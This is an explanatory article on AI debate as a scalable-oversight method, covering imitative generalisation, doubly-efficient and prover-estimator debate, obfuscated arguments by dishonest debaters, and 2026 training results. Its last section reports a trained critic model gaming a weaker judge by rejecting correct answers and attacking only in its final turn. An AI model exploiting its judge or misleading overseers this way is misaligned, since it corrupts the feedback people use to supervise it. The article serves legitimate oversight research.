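She explains the method in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* using photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. A neural network may learn that a lot of white pixels at the bottom of a picture means "husky", because on the labelled set this rule works as well as a description of the dog. It then misidentifies the huskies on grass.

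In imitative generalization, the developers instead search for written instructions, *z*, that would let a person who doesn't know the breeds label the photographs. They look for the instructions with the highest value of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions on their own. The sum runs over the labelled photographs, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people following the instructions give to the correct label *y* for photograph *x*. "A husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow" both fit the labelled photographs, but people find the description of the dog far more plausible, so it scores higher.

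People can't score every possible set of instructions, so models learn to imitate their scores. After the search, people use the highest-scoring instructions to label some of the second set, and a model learns to imitate their labels. The models only have to imitate people on examples similar to their training examples. Generalising from huskies on snow to huskies on grass is riskier, and that step depends on human judgement.

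That judgement counts for less as the data grow. Suppose people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, but the snow rule fits slightly better, so that people using it give the correct label a probability of 99% instead of 95%. The snow rule would overtake the description after 168 photographs.

In a debate, the method could help an honest debater whose only objection is that arguments of a certain kind tend to go wrong. The debater could cite the track record of such arguments, which would give the judge a reason to prefer the sound argument to the obfuscated one. The method would not help anyone find the factors of RSA-2048, because no model has learned them from experience.

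The unsolved problem is what form the instructions should take. A text that held everything a model knows would be too long to read, although debate might help people find the relevant parts. Such a text would also be hard to search for, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubted, for example, that written instructions could teach someone how proteins fold.

As an alternative, she considered a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would then not have to describe vision pixel by pixel. But the notes could be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do just as well on the training photographs. People might catch this mistake by noticing that ears, tail and coat have no effect on the detector, but it isn't clear that they could catch similar mistakes in a network whose knowledge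 is less familiar.

Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and told Filan that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different response in 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step of the computation, and the judge checks only the step that the other debater disputes. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

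An honest opponent can do the same computation and compare the two versions line by line. If the dishonest debater's final answer is wrong, there must be a first line where the versions differ, so the opponent can find the error.

For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps.

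*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model follows a written plan and often has to predict whether an expert would say that a study has clear flaws. Its opponent disputes one of these predictions, and a person checks it. Since experts don't always agree, the model can predict a probability instead, and the judge can ask for several opinions to see whether that probability is about right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote out their main theorem for such variable judgements in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

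The method fails when the written version is too long to produce. A model may answer quickly using a shortcut learned from its training data, while a justification in steps a person can judge is as long as the data. If the debaters leave steps out and expand only the disputed ones, obfuscated arguments become possible again. In a 2024 presentation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

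*How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) studies similarly efficient methods with a single prover and no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used two debaters because the best-known theorems about checking a single prover no longer hold when a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

### Test questions with known answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes a way for the honest debater to test whether the opponent can answer the questions that the opponent's argument depends on. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number has no factors in any of several ranges. The honest debater chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent which range contains a factor of the product. The honest debater already knows the answer. If the copy doesn't, the opponent's claims about the original number were probably guesses.

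The honest debater must be able to make test questions that the copy can't distinguish from real ones, which isn't always possible. In the "proof-of-work" puzzles used in cryptography, for example, a player looks for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a required output. The person who sets the puzzle has no easier way to solve it than anyone else if the output is fixed in advance, but if they can choose the output, they can pick an input first and run the function on it.

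One reader asked why the dishonest copy couldn't answer "I don't know" to the test question. The reply was that this answer would count against the copy only if the two questions were similarly hard, and nobody knew how to define "similarly hard" usefully.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed what the honest opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, but the estimator never has to find the error in a flawed argument.

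They compare this to reviewing computer code. A reviewer may be fairly sure that a long, messy program has a bug without being able to say where. Under doubly-efficient debate, the programmer would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Under this method, the reviewer can express doubt about the code, and the programmer has to supply enough tests to overcome it.

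A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average if the estimator gave the prover's answer a high probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and lists subclaims that would settle the claim.
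3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring. This determines whether the current claim would be true, and the result affects both debaters' scores.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to debate next. The estimator's probability for it carries over, and the debaters return to step 2.
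6. At the bottom of the argument, a person judges the claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is

*r*<sup>*k*</sup> × *s* × (*v* − *p*).

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover's statement sets *s*, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Because *r* is a fraction and *k* is the number of levels still to go, the stakes rise as the debate moves down. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

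The formula penalises inconsistent estimates. If the estimator gives a claim a 90% probability, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%, a prover who said "too high" gains an average of 0.4 × *r*<sup>*k*</sup>.

### Which honest arguments can win

An estimator could also attack a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. They set *r* to 1/ρ.

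Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. With 12 studies, eight are favourable, and the majority disappears if two of those eight are wrong. If the two are picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The ratio of these probabilities, ρ, is 4. If an argument instead needs all 12 of its subclaims to be true, one random error is enough to make it fail. Each subclaim then has a one-in-12 chance of being wrong, and ρ is 12.

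In a short debate about the drug, for example, the subclaims are what each study found, and a person can check any one study. With ρ = 4, the reward is at most 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for the random draw in step 4, and 1 for the human check.

| What the debaters do | Opening reward | Random draw | Human check | Prover's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prover says yes, and the estimator is honest. | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
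| The prover says yes. The estimator gives "yes" 0%, but then describes the studies correctly. | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The prover says yes. The estimator gives "yes" 0%, and says that two random favourable studies are really unfavourable. | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The prover says no, and the estimator is honest. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, the estimator's account is consistent, but it gives each favourable study only a 75% probability. The prover picks one and says "too low", a person confirms that the study was favourable, and the prover gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The estimator does best by being honest, and when it is honest, the prover does best by giving the right answer.

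This breaks down if the argument isn't stable enough for the scoring. Suppose the rewards stay the same but the conclusion requires 20 subclaims to all be true. The estimator gives the correct answer a probability of 0% and each subclaim 95%, as if exactly one subclaim, picked at random, were false. The prover then gains only 1/20 from the human check, less than the 1/16 it would receive from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by giving false probabilities.

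### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Suppose a dishonest prover says a large number has no factors. The prover divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

Under OpenAI's rules, the honest debater would have had to guess and would have picked the wrong range three times out of four. The estimator can instead give each claim a 75% probability and give zero probability to all four being true together. The random draw then always makes the conclusion false, as the estimator said it was, so the prover gains nothing from the draw.

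The prover must then say whether 75% is too low or too high. If they say it is too low, they gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying it is too high also averages zero. The prover cannot expect to profit because they do not know where the error is, which is also what protected the argument before.

The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of claims because the claims depend on one another. If it gave each of four claims a 75% probability and treated them as independent, the probability that all four are true would be about 32%, and the prover could gain by pointing out that this contradicts the estimator's first answer.

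The estimator must also know about as much as the prover. A prover who secretly knew which range held the factor could choose that range, say "too high", and gain 0.75. When a reader raised this worry in the 2025 online discussion of the method, a co-author replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power. With real models, that could mean using similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or source text. If the prover were a much stronger model, the result wouldn't hold.

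### What the theorem promises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about an argument with *d* levels. If the honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, they can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. And for every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

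where η can be as small as the developers like, at the cost of a larger estimator. The second result doesn't require stability. A prover with an unstable argument for a false answer still can't profit, so instability can cost the method true answers but doesn't let false ones win.

The proof constructs good probabilities for the estimator by starting with equal ones and adjusting them whenever some test, based on what the prover can compute, would reliably beat them. Each adjustment removes that test's advantage, and after a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. The final probabilities may still be wrong, but the prover can't exploit the errors.

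Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The estimator may also be very large. The bound on its size is multiplied by eight for every extra subclaim, so the 12 studies multiply it by about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the number of subclaims at each level as a small constant, although a real estimator might be far smaller than the bound.

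They use these results to derive a guarantee for training in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. With suitable settings, the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly after training. However, for an argument with five levels and ρ = 4, the guarantee requires each condition on the honest prover to hold for all but about one question in 410,000.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With five levels and ρ = 4, it takes on the order of 1,000 debates to get useful feedback. If the argument needs all 12 subclaims at every level, ρ is 12 and it takes about 250,000 debates, as many as the whole tree has leaves.

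The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and their names are on the corrected version of 23 July 2026.

### How much the result should change minds

In the 2025 discussion, before the correction, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading. Its authors had acknowledged a similar limit, saying they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

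Another researcher asked Barnes to explain and offered two possible explanations. She might have already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness (the ability to establish true claims) and not soundness (the ability to reject false ones), though the researcher thought the paper should still be significant news to most other people who knew about the problem. Or she might have thought that proving a small enough estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice.

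Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, where the difficulty is telling a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones. She had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. Her main objection was that the new method doesn't solve the examples in the December 2020 update.

The kind of failure depends on how the rules treat an argument that nobody can refute. OpenAI's rules accepted such arguments, so a false claim could win through an obfuscated argument. A judge who rejects them all avoids this but also rejects honest arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate is also strict, but it does better than blanket rejection because honest arguments can still win if they are stable.

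The RSA-2048 example shows what Barnes meant. The dishonest argument about factors no longer works. But the honest argument is a proof, which fails if any step is wrong, so a long proof isn't stable. The estimator can doubt every step slightly, and the honest prover may lose even though both debaters know that each step is correct. Barnes wanted rules that would detect when debaters have such knowledge.

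Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They said in 2025 that they had proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. A judge would still have to decide whether the evidence is independent, which is hard in a subject the judge doesn't know.

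The method also does not correct a judge who is consistently wrong. One reader gave the example of people who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Since the prover writes and chooses the subclaims, they could use this bias to force the estimator to either disagree with the human verdict or contradict an earlier estimate. The reply accepted that systematic bias is a serious problem and said it needs separate work.

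### Training models by debate in 2026

For years, most experiments on debate with language models did not train the models to debate. In July 2026, a group of researchers published early results from such training. Their debates had unequal roles, an idea they took partly from prover-estimator debate. A proposer answered a competition mathematics question, a critic attacked the answer, and a judge decided whether it was correct. The critic gave no probabilities, and the debaters did not divide the answer into subclaims.

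Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open language model, debated each other, and the judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen. The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. They expected training a proposer with a judge but no critic to do worse than debate, and training on the known correct answers to do best.

The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every case. With the weaker judge, debate's result fell between those of the other two methods, as the researchers had predicted. The methods did not clearly differ with the stronger judge, probably because it could already recognise almost every correct answer without a critic's help. The researchers did only one run of each kind, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer alone.

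The critic learned to exploit the judge. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct answers. The critic had learned to forcefully call every answer inadequate. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then declare the answer wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts also became less accurate, but more slowly.

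The proposer kept improving anyway, perhaps because a correct answer still had a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one. The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting answers rejected and let it speak last. OpenAI had tried to prevent both problems in its 2019 rules by having debaters move simultaneously and each defend a position of their own. The researchers likewise suggested simultaneous final statements, and also a penalty for criticism that the proposer can show to be baseless.

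The results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The critic won by attacking correct answers with empty criticism, whereas an obfuscated argument supports a wrong answer with steps that look sound. The answers were also short, and the researchers could check them against an answer key. The results are relevant to prover-estimator debate because it needs a judge who decides the final claim correctly, and here training taught a debater to make the judge decide wrongly.
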